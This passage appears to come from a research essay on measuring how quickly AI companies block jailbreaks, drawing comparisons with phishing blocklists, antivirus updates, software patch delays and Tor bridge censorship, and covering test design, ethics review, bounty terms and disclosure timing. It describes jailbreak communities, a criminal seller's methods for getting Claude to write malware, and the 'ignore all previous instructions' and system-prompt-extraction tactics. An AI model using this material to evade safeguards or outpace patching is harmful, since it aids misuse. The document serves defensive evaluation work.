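Other researchers have timed filters that one company runs centrally, and some of their studies fit AI companies better than the bridge experiments do. One such filter blocks phishing websites, which imitate real ones, such as a bank's, to steal passwords. Browsers check web addresses against a blocklist and warn users about any address on it. Google's blocklist, Safe Browsing, serves Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Based on browser market shares, it protected about 80% of desktop users and 92% of mobile users at the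 end of 2019.

That year, Oest, Safaei and colleagues began launching harmless copies of PayPal's login page, with PayPal's permission, for *PhishTime* (2020). They launched 2,862 copies, reported most of them to several organisations at once, and checked them in six desktop browsers at least every ten minutes for a week. They had adapted the system from *PhishFarm*, their earlier test with 2,380 sites. Every address was new to the blocklists, except for some they reused on purpose. The domain names were random English words, so that the name alone wouldn't identify a site as phishing.

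The table shows how Google's list performed against the sites that used no evasion techniques. Each round included 54 of these sites. Lag is the time from the researchers' report to the first warning.

| Round in 2019 | Blocked in desktop Chrome | Median lag | Blocked in mobile Chrome and Safari | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 100% | 44 minutes | 100% | 9 hours 19 minutes |
| July | 100% | 51 minutes | 56% | 35 hours 28 minutes |
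| September | 65% | 50 minutes | 13% | 159 hours 22 minutes |
| October | 98% | 60 minutes | 50% | 3 hours 5 minutes |
| November | 100% | 86 minutes | 13% | 39 hours 11 minutes |
| December | 100% | 46 minutes | 70% | 28 minutes |

One company ran the list, but the protection varied by browser and device. Firefox showed warnings an average of ten minutes after Chrome, probably because it stored the list differently, and phones often showed no warning at all. A tester who checked only desktop Chrome would have concluded that Google blocked nearly everything within an hour or so. A tester could easily make the same mistake with a jailbreak that fails in a company's main app but still works through a reseller.

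The 28-minute median for December makes phones seem faster than desktop browsers, but it leaves out the 30% of sites that phones never blocked during the week. Oest and colleagues therefore measure speed separately from coverage, which is the share of sites that the list blocks at any point in the test. A jailbreak study could do the same with variants of a technique. If the team prepared 54 variants and the company blocked half of them within a week, the 95% margin of error on coverage would be about 13 percentage points.

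The study also distinguishes discovery, which is learning that a suspicious address exists, from detection, which is recognising the site as phishing and adding it to the list. Reporting the sites immediately removed most of the discovery time, so the study mainly measured how long Google took to judge and list each one. In the bridge experiments, the censor had to find each address unaided, so the lag was mostly discovery time. The time taken to block a jailbreak is closer to the phishing measurement if counted from a private report, and closer to the bridge measurement if counted from an unreported forum post. Any comparison of the two should state this difference.

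### Why the lag depends on the attack

Phishing sites that hid from automated checks took longer to block, with median lags of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 hours on Google's list. Later, *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) found that Google's list covered 74.2% of phishing sites on attackers' own domains, with a median response time of 51 minutes, but 18.4% of those built with free web hosting services, with a median of 6 hours.

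The newest figures show even slower blocking. In October 2026, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, used AI agents to find 4,042 new scam websites and immediately reported each one to Google, three other blocklists and the site's hosting provider. Google's blocklist already covered 16.3% of the sites, and 33.0% within seven days. It did best on sites that impersonated banks, covering 70% with a median lag of about 30 hours, and worst on home improvement scams, covering 12% with a median lag of 142 hours.

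Those medians cover only the sites that Google blocked. Across all 4,042 sites, the median must be more than seven days, since two thirds were still unblocked when the monitoring ended. The researchers' scams are also harder to recognise than a copied login page, so the difference from 2019 doesn't show that Google became slower.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the reports. Coverage rose by about 675 sites, and Google confirmed that the researchers' submissions had helped it identify 83, roughly one in eight. The true number could be higher because Google may not confirm every case. Kaur and colleagues say they can't credit the whole increase to their reports, since blocklists also add sites without them. A team studying jailbreaks would have the same trouble telling whether publication had caused a fix.

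Phishing lists can also add the same domain months apart. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared several lists with the one kept by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Phishing.Database added the same domains a median of 64.4 days later and an average of 388.5 days later. So phishing lists have no standard lag that we could expect an AI company to match.

### Antivirus updates

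Antivirus researchers were timing defenders more than a decade before anyone tested Tor bridges. *Anti-Virus Outbreak Response Testing and Impact* (Marx, 2004) describes checking 30 vendors for updates every five minutes and comparing the updates with newly spreading viruses. Datamation's table of vendors' response times from that period gives averages from about 7 to almost 30 hours per virus.

Some antivirus programs recognised a virus without an update, and the testers recorded their response time as zero. This rewards good protection but confuses it with speed. A vendor that caught half the viruses in advance and took 20 hours to respond to each of the rest would average 10 hours, the same as one that took 10 hours for every virus. A team measuring jailbreak fixes would confuse the two in the same way if it counted jailbreaks that never worked on a model as instant fixes.

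Marx found that the industry's average delay had fallen slowly, from 12 hours to 10 in a year, according to Help Net Security's *New Research Suggests That Mass-Mailing Viruses Could Be a Thing Of The Past*. The article also reports an estimate that delays of three hours or less would make mass-mailing viruses nearly harmless, because an outbreak needs a few hours to gather momentum. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how quickly AI companies would need to block jailbreaks to make them nearly harmless.

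Antivirus programs also resemble AI safeguards because both have to deal with variants of known attacks. Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues (2020) explain in *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* that early programs looked for fixed sequences of bytes. When attackers altered the bytes, vendors added looser rules. As malware became more complex, these rules couldn't catch it without also flagging legitimate programs, so vendors turned to machine learning. AI companies face much the same choice between matching a published prompt exactly and training a classifier on many versions of it.

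Botacin and colleagues collected new malware in 2017 and 2018 and scanned each file daily for 30 days with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines. On the first day, fewer than half of the files were detected by at least one engine. In an international collection, that share reached 55% within 4 days and about 65% by day 23. All of the files were detected by day 29, but this result is less informative than it sounds because the researchers had included only files that some engine detected on day 30.

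Detection could also lapse. More than half of the files lost detection by at least one engine at some point, although over 90% of these later recovered. With so many engines, a small fault rate is enough to produce a figure like that. If 70 engines each had an independent 1% chance of dropping a file during the month, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.51

The finding therefore doesn't mean that any single antivirus engine was unreliable. In the year-long study by Zhu and colleagues, over half of the changes in an engine's verdict reversed the next day, and 15% came with no change in the engine's version or update date. A jailbreak that fails for one day may likewise reflect a temporary fluctuation rather than a block.

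### Software fixes that spread slowly

After a developer fixes a flaw in ordinary software, the fix still has to reach everyone's devices, a delay that hosted models mostly avoid. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) measured this delay for Linux, whose core also runs Android phones. Fixes for 17 flaws that an AI agent had exploited took a median of 181 days to get from Linux to Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10.

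The 181-day median comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone. Nine other combinations still had no fix when the study ended, and half of those had been waiting at least 154 days, so the usual delay is probably longer than 181 days. The effect of leaving out unfinished cases is clearer at an earlier step, where fixes enter the Android versions that phone makers build on. The median there was 21.5 days for fixes that arrived, but at least 71.4 days when Shehada and Qian included the cases still waiting.

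Updating a phone regularly doesn't guarantee that it gets a particular fix. For one flaw, Google had a corrected Android version ready on 1 July 2026. The Pixel 10 stayed on an older version for at least 76 more days, during which it received three system releases and two updates to the affected core software.

The wait is dangerous because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. The AI agent needed a median of 14.3 hours and $321 to turn a public Linux fix into a working attack. An AI company can update a classifier on its own servers without publishing anything, and attackers have little or no time to study the change before it takes effect.

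Automatic updates shorten the delay between releasing a fix and installing it, but they don't remove it. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates took 27 days to fix half, while manual updates took 41. By contrast, an AI company could, in principle, protect all users of its own service on the day it finishes a fix.

The fairer comparison is therefore with how long software companies take to write a fix. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. For flaws that the vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The most recent quarter had a median of 148 days, but it covered only six weeks and 28 fixes.

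The median stayed just below the deadline for ten years, which suggests that many vendors time their fixes to the deadline. For comparison, Google's Chrome team fixed problems reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026. If laws ever set deadlines for blocking jailbreaks, measured lags might also end up close to those deadlines, and would then reflect the rule more than how fast a company can work.

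The figures below don't all start from the same point, and the medians leave out cases that nobody had blocked or fixed.

| Defender and target | Typical lag | How many it blocked or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| China's firewall, default bridges, 2015–2016 | 8.5 days from public release | 19 of 22 when it first blocked each batch |
| Google's list, plain phishing sites (Oest and colleagues) | 44–86 minutes from report | 65–100% |
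| Google's list, scam sites (Kaur and colleagues) | 30–142 hours, depending on the scam | 33% within seven days |
| Antivirus vendors, about 2004 (Datamation) | 7–30 hours | Not given |
| Pixel phones, Linux fixes (Shehada and Qian) | 181 days from the Linux fix | 8 of 17 combinations |
| Software vendors, reported flaws (Lbath and colleagues) | 96–119 days from report | Not given |

AI companies are most like Google, with its blocklist, in how much they control. But the browser stays the same when Google updates the list, whereas an AI company may change its model and its classifiers in the same week. None of these studies had to separate the effects of a model change from those of a classifier change.

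### Who uses proxies?

Many people use proxies, most of them ordinary people. People in China need a way around the firewall to use Google, and many pay for a commercial "airport" service. Some people surely use proxies for crime, but blocking a proxy cuts off everyone who needs it.

People who supply proxies try to hide the addresses from the censor. Tor, for example, gives out its unlisted bridges through separate channels such as email and Telegram, and limits how many each account can get. The censor can respond by posing as a user. Fares and colleagues describe several systems meant to catch this. In one, Proximax, trusted users invite others, and if the censor blocks the proxies given to one group of invitees, that group loses trust and is given new proxies more cautiously.

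Default bridges are an exception, since Tor's developers discussed them in a public bug tracker before releasing them. This unintentionally gave the censor several days' or even weeks' notice. But the developers didn't contact the censor and offer to delay the release until it was ready, which is roughly what people do when they report a jailbreak privately to an AI company and agree to wait before publishing it.

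### Who writes jailbreaks?

Nobody has counted jailbreak users by type, and a reliable count may be impossible because many have good reason to hide. The evidence about people who write and share jailbreaks is better, and it shows that they are a mixed group.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues studied 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 131 communities. A few persistent people were partly responsible for improving the prompts, with 28 accounts refining theirs over more than 100 days. Sharing gradually moved from online communities to websites that collect prompts. A company that watched only the original forums would have found some jailbreaks late, and a researcher who relied on a collection site for publication dates might have recorded dates that were too late.

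Other jailbreak writers are professionals, including academics preparing papers, safety organisations such as FAR.AI, Amazon's researchers in the Fable 5 case, and bounty hunters, whom companies such as Anthropic pay for reports. Many of them report their jailbreaks to the company first. These jailbreaks may never become public, or may appear only after the fix, so a study that starts from public posts will mostly miss them.

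Criminals also write jailbreaks and sell products based on them. Antipov (2026), in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, a Russian news report on research by the security company Cato Networks, describes a seller called Trim. On 13 March 2026, Trim posted six methods on a criminal forum for getting Claude Opus to carry out forbidden requests, including writing malware. By 21 June, 100 days later, Trim was offering a commercial platform, built around Claude Opus 4.8, that scans websites for weaknesses and explains how to exploit them. Trim offered the first 50 testers free access and was looking for business partners.

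Antipov doesn't report any repeated test of Trim's six methods, so we can't conclude that they lasted for at least 100 days. The platform may have relied on newer prompts, and some of what it did resembles security testing that a model might agree to without a jailbreak. The 90% success rate is also Trim's own claim as a seller. The forum post does have an exact date, which we don't have for most jailbreaks.

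Trim also told readers what to do if Claude refused, such as using one of several Chinese models or running a private copy of a model on a rented server. An illegal reseller supposedly sold access to Claude's API for $4. If so, banning a customer's account would cost that customer very little.

Someone whose jailbreak stops working on one company's model can switch to another company's model in a minute, while someone whose proxy is blocked by a national firewall can look for another proxy but can't easily leave the country. A short lag at Anthropic therefore doesn't mean the public was safe after it blocked the jailbreak, because the same request might still work on Grok, Gemini or a private copy of a model.

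Some people use jailbreaks for purposes that many would approve of. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses social media users who suspect that an account spreading propaganda is a language model and use a jailbreak to expose it. Its best-known example is a widely shared screenshot that nobody has verified, so we can't tell how often this works. If the company behind the model blocked such prompts quickly, propaganda accounts would be harder to expose.

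Who publishes a jailbreak matters for the measurement because companies probably hear about some people's jailbreaks much sooner than others'. Suppose academics usually report a jailbreak a month before publication and hobbyists never report one. The lag between publication and the fix would then be shorter for academic jailbreaks, even if the company needed the same number of days to fix each kind. A team should record who found each jailbreak and whether the finder warned the company, then calculate the two groups' lags separately.

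### Addresses and techniques

A jailbreak technique can take any number of forms, and a company may block some while missing the rest, whereas a bridge address is either on a blocklist or not. There may therefore be no single date on which the company blocked the technique. This is probably the most serious weakness in the comparison with default bridges.

Censorship has a version of this problem too. Besides blocking addresses, censors look for features of the traffic, such as unusual details in how a program sets up an encrypted connection, and block anything that matches. Fares and colleagues point out that this can block innocent servers by mistake. Blocking traffic by its features is much closer to training a classifier on a technique than to adding an address to a list.

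So the better comparison is with these blocks, or with short-lived proxies such as Snowflake's. Researchers already measure what share of them a censor blocks at a given time. Jailbreak researchers can likewise measure the share of variants that a company blocks each week, and report the full curve instead of one date.

Defenders against phishing could be slow even when an attacker reused something they had already blocked. Oest and colleagues put new, disguised phishing pages on domains they had used in an earlier round of tests. Blocklists took up to 1 hour and 20 minutes longer to block these than to block plain pages on fresh domains. A jailbreak study could include a similar test by trying an altered prompt after the company has blocked the original, without publishing anything new.

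### Who can see the attempts?

A censor usually can't read what passes between a user and a proxy, because the connection is encrypted. An AI company's systems, however, process every prompt and answer in full, so they may catch a jailbreak before anyone publishes it. In that case, the publication date is a poor guide to when the company first knew.

Researchers can see less of how an AI company discovers jailbreaks than of how phishing blocklists or national censors find their targets. In the phishing tests, researchers owned the fake websites and could see in their logs when a blocklist's automated checkers visited. Of 4,158 test addresses, 4,068 received at least one such visit. The logs helped researchers distinguish sites that had probably escaped discovery from sites that were visited but given no warning, which suggested a problem with detection. People who run Tor bridges can also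 see some of a censor's scans.

A jailbreak tester has no such log, because the company examines the prompt on its own machines. Only the company's records could show why a jailbreak still works after a month.

### When a fast block is bad news

A long lag gives someone who needs a proxy more days of access, but it is bad when a jailbreak helps people make weapons. The calculations are the same in both cases, but a steep fall in the survival curve is a failure for Tor and usually a success for an AI company.

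Some of the help that AI companies block is harmless or useful, as the complaints about Fable 5's safeguards showed. Anyone who ranks companies only by how fast they block jailbreaks would reward them for blocking too much.

Because the purposes are opposite, an AI company might also cooperate with researchers, whereas no censor would help them find gaps in its blocking. In the phishing study, PayPal allowed the use of its brand and Google gave the researchers access to a reporting system that wasn't yet public. The tests revealed a drop in blocking, apparently caused by a failure in PayPal's own detection system, which PayPal then fixed. An AI company could give researchers the dates on which it received a report, started work and released each classifier. Those dates would answer questions that the proxy researchers could only guess at.

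The censorship comparison is still useful despite these differences, because the method doesn't depend on the purpose of the block. Marx was testing antivirus vendors on a fixed schedule in 2004 to make them faster, and the proxy researchers used much the same procedure in 2015 to help people evade a censor. Both recorded when a threat or address appeared, tested the defender repeatedly and noted when its response changed. The same steps work for a hosted model, as long as the team tests variants as well as the published prompt.

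The reply is weaker for explaining a lag. The proxy researchers could infer from the timing where the censor got its addresses, because they had closed off most other ways of finding a bridge. An AI company reads its own traffic, receives private reports and releases new models on its own schedule, so the same lag on a jailbreak would have many more possible causes.

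## Can outsiders run the test safely and without changing the result?

Tor co-founder Roger Dingledine pointed out in 2011, as Fifield and colleagues note, that testing a hidden proxy could reveal it to a censor. Testing a jailbreak always reveals the prompt to the company that might block it.

### What the proxy researchers told the safety board

In August 2016, the proxy researchers asked the Tor Research Safety Board to review their plan for wider tests. In the request, *Tor Research Safety Board* (Fifield, 2016), Fifield described the main risk as a censor discovering bridges early. A censor could watch a known test machine, or it could read the addresses in a new Tor Browser release and search its records for the first machines to connect to those addresses.

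| Risk in the request | The researchers' remedy or answer |
|---|---|
| A censor learns of bridges early from the test machines | Test only default bridges, never unlisted ones, and start later if early blocking becomes a problem |
| Published data expose the people who supplied test machines | Leave out the machines' addresses and the first steps of each network route |
| A firewall blocks the test machine, and the researchers think it has blocked the bridge | No remedy in the request |
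| Changing ports with every release pushes the censor towards better, automated blocking | Accept that users might lose their few days of access after each release |
| Giving stable and experimental versions different bridges shows an observer which version someone runs | Ask the board for its view |
| The censor blocks a bridge that is still disabled in the source code | Treat the risk as slight |

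The board recommends using a private test network whenever possible. In their answers to the board's questionnaire, the researchers explained why they couldn't use one: "We need a realistic adversary" (published in Dingledine, 2017, *add another set of documents to 2016-01 trsb case*). A jailbreak team has the same problem, because no company is defending the copy of a model that runs on the team's own hardware.

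The board found nothing particularly wrong with the plan. Its reply, *Re* (Elahi, 2016), suggested only that the researchers might replace any bridges that a censor blocked because of their tests. But the reply came on 16 December, 120 days after the request. The researchers had started changing ports in September, and the firewall had started blocking whole addresses in October. The researchers had warned that something similar might happen, although the port changes may not have caused it. A jailbreak team should wait for its review to finish before sending the first prompt.

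The researchers' results suggest that their tests didn't reveal any addresses. The test machines also regularly contacted Orbot's four bridges and a bridge that never appeared in any release, and the firewall left all five open for months. A censor that copied addresses from the test machines would probably have blocked those too.

### The company receives every test

A team that tries 50 jailbreaks 20 times a day for 180 days sends 180,000 jailbreak prompts. If the team starts before the jailbreaks are published, it may give the company its first copy of each one. One copy can be enough to build a defence, since Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on variants of one example and blocked nearly all similar prompts.

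The company can also identify the team from earlier prompts. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Once a prompt is public, staff could search those records for earlier copies and find the team's account, along with any unpublished jailbreaks the team was using as controls. Using a separate account for each jailbreak would reduce this risk, but dozens of accounts that send mostly jailbreaks would look like an organised attack.

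If the tests prompt a fix, the team will measure a shorter lag than there would have been without them. This effect is hard to detect because the fix looks the same whatever prompted it. An account restriction is easier to spot because harmless requests from the account fail too.

The tests could also affect other customers. A draft guide from the Internet Research Task Force treats research on a shared platform as safe only if it is unlikely to harm other users. Jailbreak tests seldom affect other users directly, but a hurried fix might, as Fable 5's new classifier did when it began to flag harmless coding requests more often.

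### Testing less often

Suppose the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing any one test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it notices at least one of *n* tests is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 20 tests a day for 60 days, the chance is about 70%. With two tests a day it falls to 11%, but the team then needs ten days to collect 20 results, which is too long to pinpoint when a quick fix happened. Testing less often helps little if an automated system examines every prompt, because the company could catch the jailbreak on the first day.

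The team can instead measure how much its own testing changes the result. It would randomly assign jailbreaks to four groups, publish two of them, and heavily test one published group and one unpublished group. The other two groups would get 20 attempts on the first day and 20 more on day 30. The invented figures below show the share of jailbreaks that had stopped working by day 30.

| | Tested 20 times a day | Tested on the first day and day 30 only |
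|---|---|---|
| Published | 70% | 50% |
| Unpublished | 30% | 10% |

In this example, frequent testing adds 20 percentage points to the share of jailbreaks that stopped working, and publication adds 40. The remaining 10% stopped working with little testing and no publication, perhaps because the company was improving its safeguards anyway. The comparison uses shares because two rounds of tests 30 days apart can't show exactly when a jailbreak stopped working.

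Such an experiment needs many jailbreaks. With 25 in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 70% and 50% is about 27 points, so the team couldn't tell the effect of testing from chance. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 13 points, but hardly anyone has 400 working, unpublished jailbreaks. The groups also have to use unrelated techniques. Otherwise, heavy testing of one jailbreak could lead the company to block another that the team had barely tested.

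A small team could still test a few jailbreaks only rarely and compare them with the ones it tests heavily. The comparison would reveal only a very large effect of testing, such as a company blocking all the heavily tested jailbreaks and almost no others.

### Permission and secrecy

A company that knows about the study can exempt the team's accounts from bans. But it can also read their prompts and fix those jailbreaks first, or apply different safeguards to those accounts. The lag would then measure how quickly the company blocks jailbreaks when it knows someone is checking. If the team keeps its accounts secret, the company has no reason to treat them differently from other accounts, and may ban them.

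As a compromise, the company could approve the study without learning which accounts or prompts belong to it. A university or another third party would hold the list of accounts. Before banning an account for jailbreaking, the company would ask whether it was on the list.

This has drawbacks for both sides. Each "yes" reveals one of the team's accounts to the company, so the team would have to retire that account or analyse its later results separately. The company might have to leave a criminal's account open while it waited for an answer. The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for jailbreak reports could hold the list, if it replied quickly.

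Some companies already offer another form of agreed access. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants free use of a test model with safeguards that reflect those on its most advanced model. A team could test this model as often as it liked without risking an ordinary account. But Anthropic knows that participants are looking for jailbreaks, and a fix might reach the test model and the public one on different days. Evaluators working inside a company could check its records to see when each model was fixed, but they depend even more on the company's permission.

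### What bounty programmes allow

Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement to get this access, and they can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. As of May 2026, Anthropic paid up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats.

OpenAI has turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The April 2026 terms of its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required participants to keep all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential.

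Bounty hunters are well placed to time a fix, because they know when they reported the jailbreak and can keep checking whether it still works. With the company's permission, they could publish only the dates of the report and the fix. An attacker would learn very little from those dates.

People outside these programmes who find jailbreaks have fewer options. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks about biological threats. OpenAI's safety bounty is broader but excludes jailbreaks that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as those that only obtain information anyone could find with a search engine. Reports from a team that tests jailbreaks with harmless requests might therefore not qualify.

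Ordinary security researchers have had more generous terms. Under a policy that Anthropic replaced in May 2026, they had to wait for written notice before disclosing a software flaw, but the company said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. The policy didn't cover adversarial testing of models, so jailbreak researchers couldn't count on its promise not to take legal action. Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith.

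### Protection from lawsuits and bans

In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* compared the policies of seven leading AI developers. None gave outside researchers comprehensive protection, according to a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. In a talk of the same name, the speaker said researchers were afraid of losing their accounts, which had already happened at many companies, and perhaps of hurting their chances of a job there.

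In January, HackerOne (2026) announced standard terms that an AI company can adopt. A company that adopts them promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, exempts researchers from some restrictions in its terms of service, and supports them if somebody else pursues a claim over authorised work. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the terms build on earlier protections, including a US Justice Department policy on good-faith security research.

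The new terms explicitly cover attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. HackerOne also says a company can't withdraw the protection afterwards or decide alone whether research was in good faith. The terms are a clear improvement on Anthropic's old policy, but each programme chooses whether to adopt them, and adopting them doesn't expand the list of systems researchers may test.

The protection also applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A team that tests Claude through Amazon's cloud might therefore need promises from both Amazon and Anthropic. A researcher who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose an account to an automated ban, so the team should ask separately for its accounts to stay open.

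### Harmless requests that a model still refuses

A team can time a fix without asking for weapon instructions by using requests that the safeguards block but that would be safe to answer. Fable 5's safety margin contains many such requests. Anthropic blocks a large share of what it calls low-risk dual-use requests, including requests to find software flaws that other tools can already find.

For example, the team could give the model old code containing Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021, and ask it to find the problem. Ordinary security scanners already detect this flaw, so a correct answer would give an attacker nothing new. The team would first have to confirm that the model refuses the request without a jailbreak.

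Some harmless requests make poor tests. People often try to get a model to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it. Anthropic publishes these instructions and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them, so a team that tested Claude with this request would record a jailbreak that never stopped working.

Testing with harmless content can also lengthen the lag. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use. If the team's Log4Shell tests are the only evidence that a jailbreak exists, the company has little reason to block it quickly.

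Results from harmless requests may not apply to dangerous ones. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get help only with requests inside the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to find Log4Shell may fail completely when someone asks for ransomware. The company might also block a technique's dangerous uses on day 3 and its harmless uses on day 40. A team that tested only harmless requests would then report 40 days, although the public was at risk for three.

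Different subjects can also have different classifiers. For instance, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud, and the company updated its biology classifier separately in August 2026. So a lag measured with code is weak evidence of how long the same technique would work for questions about biological viruses.

Under an agreement with the company, a few qualified researchers could check whether harmless requests are a reasonable substitute for dangerous ones by running a small number of both. If, for many jailbreaks, both kinds stopped working within a day or so of each other, the substitute would be reasonable for that subject. If the dates differed widely, the team should report that its lags apply only to the safety margin.

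A company could also train its classifiers to block an invented subject, such as recipes for a fictional poison, so that outsiders could freely test jailbreaks on it. Antivirus companies similarly design their programs to flag the harmless EICAR test file. But a company might keep its protections for the invented subject up to date and neglect those for real dangers.

### When to publish the results

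The proxy researchers at first released their data all at once. On 15 August 2016, *Data set on bridge reachability available* (Fifield, 2016) announced a file of about 1.5 million test results covering six months. Three days later, Fifield told the safety board that the team expected to publish new data immediately and continuously. One advantage was that bridge operators could learn promptly when their bridges had stopped running. By October, though, the team wrote in its questionnaire answers that it would publish the results after the research.

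Live data can also help a censor find bridges it has missed. The firewall's methods changed about two months after the August release. There is no evidence that the release caused the change, but a link would be hard to rule out.

Publishing live results is riskier for jailbreaks. A daily table of techniques, models and success rates would show attackers which jailbreaks currently work. The company could also use the table to decide what to fix first, so later lags would partly reflect its response to the table. Customers and regulators have good reasons to want the data, but they rarely need to know which technique works today.

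The team could wait to publish each result until the jailbreak has stopped working on every model in the study. But this would leave out the slowest cases, and a company could keep a bad result private by never fixing the jailbreak.

A fixed deadline is better. For example, the team could tell the company about any jailbreak that still works after 90 days and record its lag as censored at 90 days, meaning the lag is known only to be at least that long. Because the team sets the deadline in advance, it doesn't depend on how soon a fix was coming, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate remains valid. If a jailbreak turns out to give real help with weapons, the team should report it at once and accept the loss of data.

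Every three months, the team could then publish the share of jailbreaks that each company blocked within 7, 30 and 90 days, without naming the techniques. This would follow the safety board's advice to limit the detail of published data, for instance by grouping values. The groups can't be too small, because if the team tracked only two widely known jailbreaks on a model and reported that one still worked, an attacker would try both.

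The team could publish full results, including the prompts' names and test dates, once the jailbreaks no longer worked on current models. Until then, other researchers would have to trust the team's figures or rely on an independent reviewer to check the raw data under a confidentiality agreement.

Claims about a jailbreak are even harder to check when the finder withholds the prompt for private disclosure. Posted evidence can also mislead. In a June 2026 dispute over a hacker's posts claiming a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that some of the posted answers came from other models and that other answers contained only general public information, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

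A finder who wants to keep a prompt private could publish its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text. Adding random characters to the prompt before hashing it prevents anyone from finding it by hashing likely guesses. When the finder later releases the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the prompt existed when the hash was published. The hash can't show that the jailbreak worked that day, so a trusted third party would also have to test it and keep the results.

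## What would a measured lag say about safety?

A shorter lag means less harm only if everything else stays the same, and two jailbreaks rarely have everything else in common. The harm also depends on how many people try a jailbreak, how often it works and what they ask for. A rough exposure calculation multiplies these together:

seriously harmful answers = lag in days × attempts per day × success rate × share of attempts that are seriously harmful

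The invented figures below compare a quick fix with a slow one in two cases.

| Case | Jailbreak | Lag | Attempts per day | Success rate | Seriously harmful share | Seriously harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt that gets help with malware | 3 days | 2,000 | 60% | 5% | 180 |
| 1 | Prompt that people mostly use for explicit stories | 90 days | 400 | 50% | 0.1% | 18 |
| 2 | Short prompt, widely shared | 2 days | 5,000 | 70% | 1% | 70 |
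| 2 | Difficult method from a research paper | 60 days | 20 | 25% | 5% | 15 |

In the first case, the story prompt works for 30 times as long as the malware prompt but produces a tenth as many dangerous answers, because hardly anyone uses it for anything dangerous. In the second, the method from the paper attracts a larger share of dangerous requests, but few people try it and it usually fails.

The formula is crude because it assumes that dangerous requests succeed as often as harmless ones and that interest in a jailbreak stays constant. Suppose instead that attempts with the widely shared prompt start at 5,000 a day and halve every day. A two-day lag would then allow 7,500 attempts, and never fixing the jailbreak would allow only 10,000. Taking 60 days instead of two would add about a third to the exposure, whereas the formula would multiply it by 30.

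The calculation also treats all seriously harmful answers alike. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training members to use jailbreaks to design explosives and plan attacks. A few dozen answers to such a group could do more damage than thousands of answers to people who are only testing the model.

### Daily patching in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who works on the attack for more than two weeks.

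The company collects jailbreaks from its classifiers, its bounty programme and the internet. It adds them to the training data for its main model and its classifiers, and updates both every 24 hours. This is ambitious compared with the 1–10 days that Anthropic has given for many fixes to its classifiers alone.

To estimate the risk, the company pays a red team to get a set of harmful requests answered, and records how long its members spend getting around the safeguards. It adds this time to the time a novice would need with an unprotected assistant:

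time with safeguards = *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many the novice can use per day, and *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading safeguards. The novice's chance of success after this longer time is the same as it would have been after *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. The yearly risk is then

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attacks attempted per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to work. Subtracting the risk without any AI assistant gives the risk that the assistant adds.

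Patching speed has no symbol, but it affects *E*(*r*) because a novice whose jailbreak stops working has to find another. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers, can use three a day, and takes two days to find a working jailbreak. Without safeguards, the work would take 20 days. If each jailbreak lasts one day, the novice needs 20 of them and spends 40 days searching, for a total of 60 days. If each lasts ten days, the novice needs only two and finishes in 24 days. A novice willing to work for a month would therefore finish only if patching were slower.

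An ordinary red-team exercise would miss much of this effect. A tester who found a universal jailbreak in the morning could get every test request answered before the next daily update, whereas a real novice would also have to spend time on the rest of the attack. The imaginary company therefore updates its safeguards during the test, every 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first.

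Red-teamers may also find too few jailbreaks to show how well patching works. When they find one, the company can edit it into several variants and give each to a different member of the team. This provides several observations of how patching affects an attacker who already has a working jailbreak. Because the variants share a technique, they provide less information than the same number of separate discoveries would.

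Speed also matters in the company's promise to correct any dangerous deployment within a month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary, and the three-month result depends on their model's inputs.

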